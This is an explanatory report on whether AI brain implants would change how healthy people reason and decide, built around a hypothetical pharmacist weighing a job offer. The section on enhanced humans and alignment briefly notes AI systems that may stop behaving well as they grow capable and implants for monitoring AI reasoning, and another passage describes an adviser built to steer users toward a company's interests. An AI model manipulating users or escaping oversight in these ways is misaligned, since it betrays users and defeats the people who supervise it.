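# AI brain implants and human judgment: whether enhanced people would reason and decide differently, and whether their decisions would still be human

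## The question and the device

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into computer output, and some designs also send signals back into the brain. Surgeons have implanted these systems mainly in people who have lost the use of their hands or their voice, but several of the technology's backers want to build an implant that would help healthy people think. Such a device would be involved in decisions as well as movements. Would people with such an implant reason and choose differently, and would their choices still be recognisably human, and their own?

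Ruth, a hypothetical hospital pharmacist, has a job offer from another city. The pay is a fifth higher and she would run the department, but her mother, who lives ten minutes away, has begun to need help. Ruth's last move, six years ago, made her miserable for most of a year, though she now remembers it as an adventure. Without an implant, she would make lists, ring friends, change her mind a few times and choose. An implant would remind her of facts she has half forgotten, compare the two jobs on the points she has told it she cares about, and suggest one of them. Ruth would still make a choice, but it is hard to say how much of the choosing would be hers.

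### Weak AI and three ways into a decision

The software in Ruth's implant is weak AI in the everyday technical sense, meaning that it does particular tasks for its user and has no aims of its own, so it has no preference about whether she moves or stays. Philosophers also use the term for AI that simulates a mind without having one, but Ruth's problem would be the same whether or not her implant has an inner life.

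A "weak" AI has a narrow range of abilities but may be very skilled within it. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was superhuman in one narrow domain. A device that only compared job offers might likewise do so far better than Ruth. If so, the question is harder, because a device that gave bad advice would be easy to ignore.

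An AI implant is a device placed in or on the brain that uses a learned model (software that gets its behaviour from training data) to interpret brain activity and return advice, completed output or stimulation. These three outputs affect decisions in quite different ways.

An implant that advises shows the person a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to her. Ruth might learn, for example, that people with her history tend to be less happy two years after a move like this one. The closest existing medical device is an implant that warns people with epilepsy of a coming seizure. People already routinely get this sort of advice without an implant. Erler and Müller list shopping assistants, diagnostic support for doctors and automated financial advisers. They also describe two proposals for moral advisers. One works out what the user's stated values imply, and the other asks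 her Socratic questions until she has thought the matter through. Ruth's implant could use either approach, but she would do much more of the thinking herself with the Socratic one.

An implant that completes takes a partial signal and produces the finished action or sentence. Speech BCIs do this for people with paralysis. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) reports that the speed of such communication rose from 15 words a minute in 2021 to 78 in 2023. The best implants then had around 1,000 electrodes, each picking up a few neurons at most out of roughly 16 billion in the human cortex, so the software had to infer much of what the person intended. Suppose Ruth begins a reply to the hospital with "Thank you, I would" and the implant finishes it with "be delighted to accept". The sentence is fluent and likely,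 but it may not be what she was about to say.

A modulating implant stimulates the brain circuits used in making decisions, as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can do as a side effect. Ruth gets no message from it, but the move frightens her less than it did last week. Gordon and Seth raise the possibility that someone could implant specific intentions, so that a device changes what a person wishes as well as what she does. They trace this worry to Wilder Penfield's experiments of the 1930s, in which targeted stimulation could produce a desire to move. Nobody can now implant intentions with any precision.

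Gordon and Seth sort BCIs by the direction of the signal, "inside out" for recording and "outside in" for stimulation. Their categories don't match the ones used here, because stimulation can also carry information. They mention feeding compass bearings or stock prices into the brain as a new sense. A person who felt which way was north would be receiving advice through stimulation, and she could disregard it. Modulation, unlike advice, changes how she weighs things without giving her anything to weigh.

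### Enhancement, augmentation and the calculator

Most writing on the subject calls all of this "enhancement", even though it matters for Ruth whether a device improves her own functioning or does the work for her. Erler and Müller define human enhancement as a technological intervention that improves a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives her a capability that people normally lack. They distinguish enhancements from useful tools. A calculator gives its owner the right product of two long numbers without improving her arithmetic, because it does the calculation for her. They propose the name "intellectual augmentation" for the wider category that includes both true enhancements and tools that improve decisions without altering the person's functioning.

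The distinction applies whether the device is inside or outside the skull. An implant that compares job offers for Ruth and advises her is like a calculator, because when it is off, she compares offers no better than before. An implant that steadied her attention by stimulation, so that she herself held more of the comparison in mind, would meet the stricter standard. Erler and Müller allow that the extended mind thesis, on which notebooks and phones can form part of a person's mind, might undermine this distinction. Gordon and Seth use the same thesis to analyze enhancing BCIs, and they think an implant's immediacy could make it different in kind from a notebook. But speed of access seems a weak reason to credit Ruth with the comparison, especially if she could not explain how it was made.

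The classification may matter less to regulators. In a 2026 project with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, RAND reviewed the literature, interviewed technical and legal experts, and used workshops to build a framework that separates augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation. The project team concluded that the governance problems depend mostly on how and where people use a device, what expectations it creates, and who bears the risk and who has control, and much less on whether a use counts as augmentation. Its nine recommendations include protecting the right to refuse a device and promoting reversibility. This approach is sensible for law, but the difference between doing a task better and having it done for her remains central to the narrower question about Ruth's judgment.

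### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has an implant like Ruth's. Swetlitz, Rai and Tong report in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy* that still only hundreds of people have implanted BCIs, not counting those with deep brain stimulation, an older and simpler technology. They add that just a few companies have permission to sell a device, for limited uses.

China took the largest regulatory step of the year. On 13 March 2026, Neuracle Technology received a registration certificate for NEO, an implant that helps people move a paralysed hand (Zhou, 2026, *Shanghai enterprise gets world's first approval for implantable BMI medical device*). The regulator called it the first invasive device of its kind to enter clinical use anywhere. NEO had been tested in 32 trial cases, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). It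 is approved for a small group of people, those aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp and have quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury in the neck (Gong, 2026, *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*). NEO restores a function but does not decide what its user should pick up.

The best-known developer in the United States is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. In November 2026 it announced that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin what it calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company bases its request to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has cleared the trial but has not approved the implant, which remains investigational. Neuralink says more than 30 people have taken part in its work so far, and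 that people with ALS, a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement, may be eligible for the new study.

The closest thing to Ruth's device is a Neuralink demonstration described in РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки*. A participant with severe speech impairment silently says "Hey Neuralink" and formulates a command, which Grok, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI, carries out on a connected computer. Neuralink gave no figures for how accurately the system decodes speech. The implant picks up the silent speech, and an ordinary AI agent outside the head does the rest. The first version of Ruth's implant would probably also be a familiar kind of AI assistant with a neural keyboard attached.

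Talk about brain implants goes well beyond what they do now. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and describes AI "fused right into his brain". But by the same account, the implant only gives Arbaugh control of a cursor. When he plays chess, he plans the attack himself and uses the implant to make the move on the screen. The larger ambitions are nonetheless real and funded. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that Neuralink hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030. Musk presents the implants as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI, an aim that Mint's *Would you get a brain chip implant?* treats with some suspicion. OpenAI is co-funding Merge Labs, a BCI start-up whose expected valuation is $850 million according to the Centre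 for Future Generations' *Wired for the future*.

The first obstacle to achieving these aims in healthy customers is surgical risk. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the safety of several implant designs and found small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, incomplete long-term follow-up and little data from removed devices. Tu declines to treat any design as generally safe. A person who cannot speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but Ruth, who can make a list on paper, has much less reason to. The second obstacle is ignorance about the brain. Gordon and Seth argue that a goal such as better memory is unlikely to correspond to any single target that an electrode could stimulate, and they expect enhancement devices in the near term to do little more than control phone apps. Healthy people who use neurotechnology today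 mostly use wearable devices. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, describes a $1.2 million US Air Force project to find out whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness.

No implant has been proven to improve a healthy person's thinking, so the evidence about Ruth has to come from related technologies. Medical implants are also in the brain, but they do a different job and their users are ill. AI advisers on a screen do roughly the same job as an enhancing implant, but from outside the head. If early enhancing implants turn out to be AI assistants with a neural keyboard, findings about screen advice should apply to them fairly well. Those findings would tell us little about an implant that modulates brain activity.

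### Choices, values and identity

People who say that an implant would "change who you are" may be making any of three claims, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

They may mean that Ruth's choices would change. The implant reminds her how bad her last move was, and she turns down a job she would otherwise have taken. She still wants the same things but knows more about how to get them. A good friend with a long memory could have had the same effect.

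They may mean that her values would change. Suppose that after a year with the implant Ruth cares less about living near her mother and more about running a department. She might still make the same choice as before, because the higher pay would have been reason enough either way. An observer who recorded only her decisions would see no difference, but her values would have changed, as they did not with the reminder about the last move.

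Or they may mean that she would no longer be numerically the same person, that is, the same individual who signed the surgical consent form. This is different from being similar to her earlier self. People whose values change after a conversion or a bereavement are still responsible for their mortgages. Theories of personal identity disagree about how much psychological change a person can survive, but hardly anyone holds that a new attitude to her career would make her a different individual.

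It is easy to slide from saying that a person's values have changed to saying that she has become someone else. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) ask whether a trial participant who agreed in advance to the removal of her implant is still bound by that agreement once she experiences the device as part of herself. They write that the "I" who consents beforehand is not identical, in ethically relevant respects, to the "I" who must later give the device up. If this meant that the two were numerically different people, it would defeat their own argument, because someone else's agreement would clearly not bind her. Their problem arises because one person has changed in what she depends on and cares about, and the qualification about ethically relevant respects suggests that they see this.

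### Four tests of a recognisably human decision

"Recognisably human" needs a working definition before evidence can bear on it. The four tests below were devised for this report and are not based on any published standard.

- Prediction: a model fitted to unaided human choices predicts the decision.
- Reasons: other people can follow the reasons for it.
- Endorsement: the person before enhancement would accept the way she reached it.
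- Control: the person can assess the device's part in it, and can overrule that part.

To apply the prediction test, a researcher would collect job choices from people without implants and describe each offer by features such as pay and distance from family. The researcher would then fit a statistical model to the data and see how much probability it gives to Ruth's choice. This tests whether the choice is human if the data come from people in general, or whether it is like her if they come from her own past. In both cases, the researcher has to include the facts that the implant supplied, because otherwise a choice will look alien merely for being well informed.

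The reasons test is the easiest to cheat on, because a language model can write a plausible justification for nearly any choice, including one made on other grounds. The endorsement test concerns the method rather than the outcome, so Ruth may come to hate the new city and still think she made the decision properly. Zhao and Lin raise a problem about consent that also weakens this test. Nobody knows before the operation what living with an implant is like, so the earlier Ruth gives her verdict partly in ignorance.

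To have control over the device, Ruth must be free to reject its recommendations and able to tell whether they are any good, and she may have that freedom without that ability. Erler and Müller want AI advisers to give a detailed justification with every recommendation, though they concede that the design of some AI systems makes this difficult. They also point out that a company could build its adviser to steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. If a recruitment agency had paid for Ruth's implant, being free to reject the implant's advice would protect her only if she had some reason to distrust it.

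Ruth's implant recommends that she stay where she is, based on a pattern in six years of her records that she has never seen. She reads the one-line summary, feels relieved, and declines the job. Plenty of people with an ageing parent nearby would do the same, so the choice passes the prediction test. She tells her friends that she did not want to be far from her mother, and they understand at once. But before the operation Ruth had said that she wanted help with the facts and meant to do the weighing herself, so the decision fails the endorsement test. It also fails half of the control test, because she could have refused the advice but could not examine it. The decision looks ordinary to everyone around her, but the two tests it fails depend on how she reached it.

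A stranger-looking choice can do better. Suppose the implant finds a clause in the new hospital's pension scheme that would let Ruth work three days a week from age 50. She spends a weekend checking it, rings the pension office, and accepts the job on a plan that involves moving her mother too. A model of unaided choices might give this a very low probability even if it were supplied with the clause, because few people would build a plan around that clause. Her friends follow the reasoning once she explains it, the earlier Ruth would have been delighted with the method, and she verified the device's contribution herself. Failing the prediction test seems harmless here, and perhaps we should expect better judgment to fail it.

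If the implant modulates, Ruth's stimulator makes her less anxious and she accepts the job, citing the pay and the promotion. The choice is common and her reasons are good. Whether the earlier Ruth would have endorsed this way of reaching the decision depends on whether she saw her anxiety as a nuisance or as a fair warning about moving. This version does worst on control. Ruth could switch the stimulator off if she suspected it was influencing her, but it has shown her no recommendation to disagree with, and it partly produces the calm in which she would judge its influence.

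People without implants fail these tests too. Without the device, Ruth might take the job after one bad week at work, for reasons she could not explain and in a way she would have deplored a month earlier. Nobody would call that decision inhuman. The useful comparison is therefore between Ruth with the device and Ruth on an ordinary day without it.

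## The case that the same person would choose better

Ruth has an evening or two to think about the job, can hold only a few considerations in mind at once, and remembers her last move as better than it was. People who hold the continuity position think an implant would ease these limits and change nothing else about her. Her choices might change, perhaps often, but they would still follow from what she already cares about and how she already weighs reasons. The effect would be roughly like the difference between Ruth at the end of a double shift and Ruth after a good night's sleep.

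### Cheaper thinking, unchanged values

The most precise version of this view comes from cognitive science. Economists traditionally modelled a rational person as someone who picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Psychologists then found that people systematically break this rule. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that many of these apparent mistakes make sense once thinking has a price. Time and attention that a person spends on one decision are unavailable for the next, so she does best to economise on how she decides. In simplified form, their criterion selects, from all the methods that a given brain can carry out, the method *h* with the highest value of

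E[utility of the result, using *h*] − E[cost of thinking, using *h*]

where E stands for the expected (probability-weighted) value, and the cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort.

Some invented numbers show how this applies to an implant. Suppose picking the better of two jobs is worth 50 points to Ruth and picking the worse one is worth nothing. Her quick rule is to stay where she is unless an offer is spectacular. It gives the right answer 70% of the time and takes 1 point of effort, so its net value is 0.7 × 50 − 1 = 34. Comparing the jobs on everything she cares about would give the right answer 90% of the time, but she would lose 15 points to worry and lost evenings, for a net value of 0.9 × 50 − 15 = 30. Ruth is therefore sensible to use the quick rule. Now suppose an implant collects the facts and lays them side by side, so that the full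 comparison takes only 3 points of effort. Its net value rises to 42, and she switches to it.

Ruth wants the same things throughout, but her behaviour could change a good deal. When there are two options, a rule that is right 70% of the time and a comparison that is right 90% of the time must give different answers in at least 20% of cases, and could do so in as many as 40%. A researcher who had fitted a model to her old choices would find that it mispredicted many of the new ones, and might wrongly conclude that her priorities had shifted.

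Ruth already uses the full comparison for the biggest decisions of her life, and the implant would let her use it for moderately important ones too. Without the implant, the full comparison takes 14 more points of effort than the quick rule, so its extra accuracy justifies the effort only when a right choice is worth more than 70 points. With the implant, the extra effort falls to 2 points and the threshold falls to 10.

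Lieder and Griffiths review similar patterns in real behaviour. Consumers may fail to spend less as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free, because their attention is limited. An implant that kept the balance in view might make someone thriftier without making her value money more. People also dwell on the best and worst possible outcomes, which may draw them to lottery tickets and put them off flying. Someone who could also keep the likely outcomes in mind might book the flight, and she would probably not feel that anyone had tampered with her values.

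People don't do this arithmetic before deciding how to think. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good methods for most situations, and people use those. This complicates the continuity position, since someone who wakes up with an implant still has habits suited to a brain without one. Lieder and Griffiths treat mental limits as fixed, though they note that a large enough change in those limits may mean redoing the analysis. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In simple perceptual tasks, for instance, people gather more evidence than would earn them the most reward for their time. If people are somewhat off the optimum with the brains they have always had, I expect their adjustment to an implant to be fairly messy.

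A more basic weakness is that the formula treats values and costs as separate. If an implant enters the calculation only by lowering the cost of thinking, the values can't change. A real device might change both. A stimulator that calmed Ruth would make thinking about moving less unpleasant, which lowers a cost, and might also make moving itself seem less bad, which changes a value. Even an implant that only helped her reason might lead her to want different things, and no formula can settle whether it would.

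### When the comparison leaves something out

The example also assumed that the implant's comparison covers everything Ruth cares about. Suppose the new job scores, on her own scale, +6 for pay, +5 for running the department, −9 for the distance from her mother and −4 for the upheaval. The total is −2, so she should stay. The implant has the salary figures, the job description and her records of the last move. It has almost nothing about her mother, because Ruth has never needed to write down that she likes to drop in on the way home. Without the −9, the total is +7 and the comparison favours the move.

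If Ruth accepts the result, anyone watching will think she cares less about her mother than she used to. Her feelings haven't changed, but the comparison gave them no weight.

Unaided people leave things out too. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which a decision-maker considers a few variables and assumes default values for the rest. They say it predicts people's choices better than expected utility theory does. Ruth's quick rule ignores nearly everything about the new job. But her omissions vary with her mood and whom she talks to, whereas a device would probably leave out what is hard to record, and would do so in every decision it helped with. After several hundred choices that each gave slightly too little weight to the same unrecorded thing, Ruth might start to believe that she no longer cared about it.

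This problem is worse because the implant takes little effort to use. Suppose the omissions reduce the accuracy of its comparison to 80%. For a decision worth 50 points, its net value is still 37, better than the quick rule's 34, so Ruth gains by using it. But for a decision worth 100 points, she would have made the full comparison herself before the operation, for a net value of 90 − 15 = 75. The implant's comparison gives 80 − 3 = 77, so she uses it. She is then right 80% of the time instead of 90%, but her net value is higher because she saves effort. With these numbers, the same thing happens for every decision worth between 70 and 120 points.

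A defender of continuity can accept this, because Ruth is trading accuracy against effort just as she always has. But "the same person would choose better" then partly means that she would choose with less effort. Ruth could try to recover the lost accuracy by checking what is on the list before she looks at the answer. If checking took 2 points of effort and restored the accuracy to 90%, the comparison for the 50-point decision would be worth 40, which beats accepting the device's first answer. But people with a fluent adviser might not bother to check.

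### Notebooks, calculators and implants

Even a complete comparison might not seem to be Ruth's own if a device made it. The best-known reply is the extended mind thesis, from Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). They defend "active externalism", the view that things outside the body can play an active part in thinking and so belong to the mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook what other people would memorise. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

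The example rests on their parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* quotes in full. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as thinking had it happened inside the head. Mordacci (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Personal Identity*, applies a version of this to enhancement. He finds no morally relevant difference between education, drugs that improve brain function, and implants. He argues that people should want to preserve their personal identity, and that the biological state of their minds matters only so far as it serves that identity. He therefore sees no general objection to cognitive enhancement, though any technique, even a very old one, can do harm if it reduces a person's power to shape who she is.

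Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he says it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources. If he is right, Ruth never had a purely biological mind for the implant to spoil. She has been thinking with pens, drug-interaction tables and other people since she was a student.

Otto, however, wrote the notebook himself. The Agent Communications Vault's reference page *The Extended Mind* lists four conditions for counting stored information as a person's belief: it is constantly present, she can access it easily, she accepts it automatically, and she endorsed it at some earlier point. Ruth's implant would meet every condition except the last. It would be in her head all day, and she might accept its output too automatically. But a recommendation based on a pattern she has never seen is new to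 her. She did not already believe it, just as Otto would not already believe an entry that a stranger had added to his notebook while he slept.

A reasonable reply starts from the philosopher Brie Gertler's point that the original argument has two parts, and that Otto belongs only to the second. The first part is about a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her and uses all the time, and its conclusion is that processing outside the brain can be part of her thinking. An implant that produces new answers is more like the calculator than like Otto's notebook. It would be absurd to require a person to endorse each answer in advance, because ordinary thought could not meet that requirement either. When Ruth works out a dose for a child, she has not endorsed the number beforehand. It is hers because she has adopted the method that produced it. Her implant's comparison of jobs might be hers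 in the same way if she had adopted its method.

This is compatible with Erler and Müller's use of the same example, because Ruth together with a calculator is good at arithmetic even if Ruth alone is no better than before. But both sides can easily accept this example, because everyone agrees on what a correct multiplication is and hardly anybody thinks that long division reveals a person's character. Choosing between a career and an ailing parent is a different kind of task. *The extended hollowed mind* makes this distinction, accepting the comparison with calculators when people hand over retrieval or routine procedures, but rejecting it for what the article calls integrative reasoning, which means combining considerations into a judgment.

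Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should count as part of the self, but they similarly concede that generative AI differs from older tools because it evaluates alternatives and recommends actions. They want people to set the goals and make the value judgments, while the AI contributes pattern recognition and inference. They see unstructured delegation as the danger, rather than delegation itself. Their version of the continuity position would hold for Ruth only if she kept setting the goals and making the value judgments herself.

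Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use "midtended" to describe cognition that falls between creation a person steers from within and thinking that extends into outside tools. Ruth's reply, which the implant finished with "be delighted to accept", is a fair example. She had begun the reply and was steering it, but she had not formed those words, and she may not even have made the decision they express.

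I think the extended mind thesis establishes that a process can be part of someone's thinking even if it runs on silicon. But a comparison that ran on a recruitment agency's server would not become Ruth's thinking just because it moved inside her skull. Her relation to the process seems to matter much more, particularly whether she adopted it knowing roughly how it works and whether she could do without it. An implant that reminded her of facts could meet that standard quite easily, but one that did the final weighing of her options would meet it only if she could follow how it weighed them.

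### How much could a weak implant add?

A more modest argument that the person would stay the same is that the implant would not do very much. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, it ignores how hard the keys are struck, because that doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second.

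Zheng and Meister test whether slow fingers explain this low rate by considering competitors who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder took in the arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, excluding the time spent solving it. Across the activities they review, the rates run from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects at a glance. Ten bits a second is therefore a rough figure, but the senses gather around a billion bits a second, so a factor of five makes little difference to the gap.

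Elon Musk has said that communicating through one's fingers is too slow and that a Neuralink implant would fix the problem. Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". People could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though they were doing all of them at once, and imagine a rich inner stream waiting for a faster outlet. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The implants they review are slower. One decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another decoded speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half a fast typist's speed.

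Not everyone accepts 10 bits a second as a ceiling. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so a faster internal stream of plans remains possible. Jiang still expects diminishing returns. More electrodes would give a cleaner signal and fewer errors, but eventually the limit would be how quickly a person can form an intention, recognise the decoded version as what she meant, and authorise it. Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, objects that the case against fast interfaces depends entirely on the claim that 10 bits a second captures the full range of human experience, and it points to the continuous feedback between senses and muscles in complex movement. That objection seems good for an implant that controls a robotic arm, but it has less force for a decision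 about a job, where the outcome is a choice among a few options.

Implants that send information into the brain seem to face a similar limit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI, has a companion website with a page called *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* The page points out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and that the visual cortex is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and researchers are still far from knowing the format the brain stores those in. With the implants that companies can build today, Ruth would probably take in a comparison of two jobs about as fast as she could read it on her phone.

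But even a slow channel can carry a message that settles a decision. "Stay" or "go" is a single bit, which Ruth could receive in a tenth of a second at 10 bits a second. The bandwidth argument supports the claim that an implant would add little to a phone running the same software. It gives no reason to think that the phone itself has little effect on people's decisions, so it should not reassure someone who worries about AI advice in general.

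It also assumes that an implant can act only through conscious thought, but stimulation need not. Zheng and Meister consider unconscious processing mainly as a possible way of getting detailed information into the brain, and they find that very little gets in that way. They cite experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised itself. They calculate that the kittens needed to absorb only about two bits to learn the new distribution of angles, and they take this as evidence that unconscious learning is also slow. For a person with a stimulator, though, it is more worrying how much two bits could change. The paper also describes how the overall level of dopamine, a single quantity, changes visual processing across the whole retina. If so little information can have such wide effects, a crude stimulator might alter how Ruth weighs a risk without her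 knowing.

Electrodes also reach few neurons, but this mainly limits how well an implant can read a detailed thought. Stimulation needs much less precision to shift a mood or a choice. For speech, Jiang relies on the person to confirm what the device has decoded. Closed-loop stimulation has no such step, since the device automatically adjusts its output to the activity it records. Jiang mentions working examples of this for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. So the argument that implants will have modest effects is fairly good for implants that advise or complete, but poor for implants that modulate brain activity.

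Some caution is needed even for advice, because nobody knows why thought is slow. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of a decision circuit that needed just 2,000 simulated neurons, and calculate that hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. Yet people pursue one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves in sequence. An implant that let Ruth think through both futures at once would be a much bigger change than a better phone. I don't expect a weak AI to manage this, but we shouldn't assume the limit is permanent when we don't know its cause.

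### Enhanced humans and AI alignment

Some people who fear advanced AI have more at stake in the continuity position than Ruth does. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue aims that people would endorse. Today's researchers may not be clever enough to solve it, so one proposal is to make cleverer researchers first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports this because smarter humans might help humanity find a way out, but it says augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research. It rejects Musk's hope that implants will let people keep pace with AI, arguing that an augmented human would do no better against a superintelligence than a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology would have done against the Model T.

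The proposal is attractive because it starts with people whose motives are already acceptable. A trained AI system may behave well for reasons nobody understands, and may stop doing so as it becomes more capable. A decent person already cares about others, and if she gains only memory and speed, she should go on caring, so the people she helps can trust her with problems they can't follow. The proposal therefore assumes the continuity position, that values survive enhancement.

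Some people in the same community doubt it. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav, a pseudonymous writer who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, collects arguments on both sides. An implant might improve human reasoning generally, or let a supervisor follow an AI system's thinking in real time and spot undesirable steps. But most proposals for "merging" with AI amount to faster interaction, and a person at a keyboard could do the same things more slowly. If an implant doubled a supervisor's effectiveness, the advantage would disappear once the AI system became twice as capable. The same implants would also speed up the researchers who are making AI more powerful. After weighing these arguments, niplav valued research on such interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before, but remained unconvinced that it was a serious route to alignment.

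Two of niplav's worries are that enhancement would change people's values, and that it would preserve them without adding what niplav calls wisdom. Greatly enhanced people might become drunk with power, or might go through an "ontological crisis", in which someone's picture of the world changes so much that she can no longer say what her old values refer to. The second worry arises because many of the people building advanced AI are already very intelligent but, in niplav's view, are doing something they would not endorse on reflection. Extra intelligence might just make them better at it. In that case the continuity position would be true, but the plan would still fail because people would remain reckless after enhancement. niplav allows that wisdom may not exist as a separate trait, in which case quicker minds might work through the arguments about risk sooner and change course.

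Continuity is most believable when the change is small, as when comparing two jobs takes Ruth 3 points rather than 15. Researchers would need a far larger improvement to solve a problem that has defeated everyone so far, and the small effects of a weak implant can't show that such an improvement would leave their values intact. That would take evidence that values hold steady across a large gain in ability, which nobody can collect yet because implants have not produced even a small gain. Presumably it would be sensible to enhance people a little at a time and stop if their values began to drift, but this would work only if someone could detect the drift.

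## The case that the implant would take over the judging

According to the displacement position, Ruth could keep her character and all her values and still lose most of her say in what she does. She would still want to live near her mother, but the implant would settle more and more of her decisions before that wish had any effect. This could happen even if her decisions were getting better.

Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, borrows a point from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that shows how an implant could take over the judging. Pen and paper let a person do harder sums, but they also change what she does, from holding numbers in mind to writing them down and following a procedure. Ruth and her implant might together choose jobs better than Ruth alone, but she might only approve an answer instead of weighing two futures herself. People who fear that the implant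 would displace her judgment expect her approval to become a formality.

### An answer before the question

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, a scheme that Daniel Kahneman made famous. In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) propose adding a "System 0", an artificial layer that prepares the information the other two work on.

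Four of the five proposers develop the idea in *Before You Think* (2026). Their example is the AI summary at the top of a Google search. The user leaves the chore of choosing which websites matter to the software, and what she learns about the subject depends on its choices. They think this increasingly happens before the user has formed a question.

Suppose the new hospital's letter reaches Ruth in a week when she gets forty others. Her implant ranks it low because she has never applied for a job outside the city, so she doesn't read it and never considers the job. Or suppose she does read it, and the implant immediately reminds her of the last move. She recoils at the idea of moving, and when she deliberates she finds good reasons to stay. Her intuition and deliberation are both working normally, but the implant picked what they had to work with.

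Newspapers also select what their readers think about. Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper makes the same visible selection for everyone, while an AI system keeps adjusting its selection to each user. The difference is real, but their evidence for a separate System 0 is less convincing than the idea itself. They point to habitual users of satellite navigation, who get lost without it and are worse at finding their own way. Drivers who deliberately consulted a map app at every junction might lose the same skill, so the finding doesn't show that the software acts before thought begins.

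Jara-Ettinger, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?*, says that people have worried about critical thinking with every advance and "it hasn't quite happened". Socrates, for example, complained that writing would ruin memory. Danaher thinks this comparison proves little, because we can dismiss Socrates only now that we know how writing turned out, and AI assistants may change thinking in different ways.

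### Why checking stops paying

The central mechanism of displacement doesn't depend on System 0. It needs only a device that is usually right and a person who values her time. Checking one of its answers is worth the effort when

(1 − *a*) × *d* × *V* > *c*

where *a* is the device's accuracy, *d* is the share of its errors that a check would catch and correct, *V* is what an uncorrected error costs, and *c* is the effort of checking. As before, let a wrong choice cost Ruth 50 points and a check cost 2, and let a check catch half the errors. She should then check whenever the device is less than 92% accurate. The table follows her through 1,000 such decisions, all with invented numbers.

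| Device's accuracy | Errors it makes | Expected gain from one check | Does checking pay? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 5 points | Yes | 100 |
| 91% | 90 | 2.25 points | Yes | 45 |
| 93% | 70 | 1.75 points | No | 70 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.25 points | No | 10 |

Ruth makes more mistakes in the third row than in the second, even though the device is better. She is still acting sensibly, because saving the effort matters more to her than avoiding the errors she lets through. If the device were 99% accurate, checking would be worthwhile only for decisions worth more than 400 points, eight times as much as the job.

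Once Ruth stops checking the device's decisions, she also stops learning how accurate it is. When it was 91% accurate, she caught 45 errors in every thousand decisions, which reminded her that it made mistakes. Now she catches none, and she would still catch none if a software update cut its accuracy to 75%. She would notice some errors afterward, such as a ticket for the wrong train. But if she wrongly turned down a job, she would never see how taking it would have turned out.

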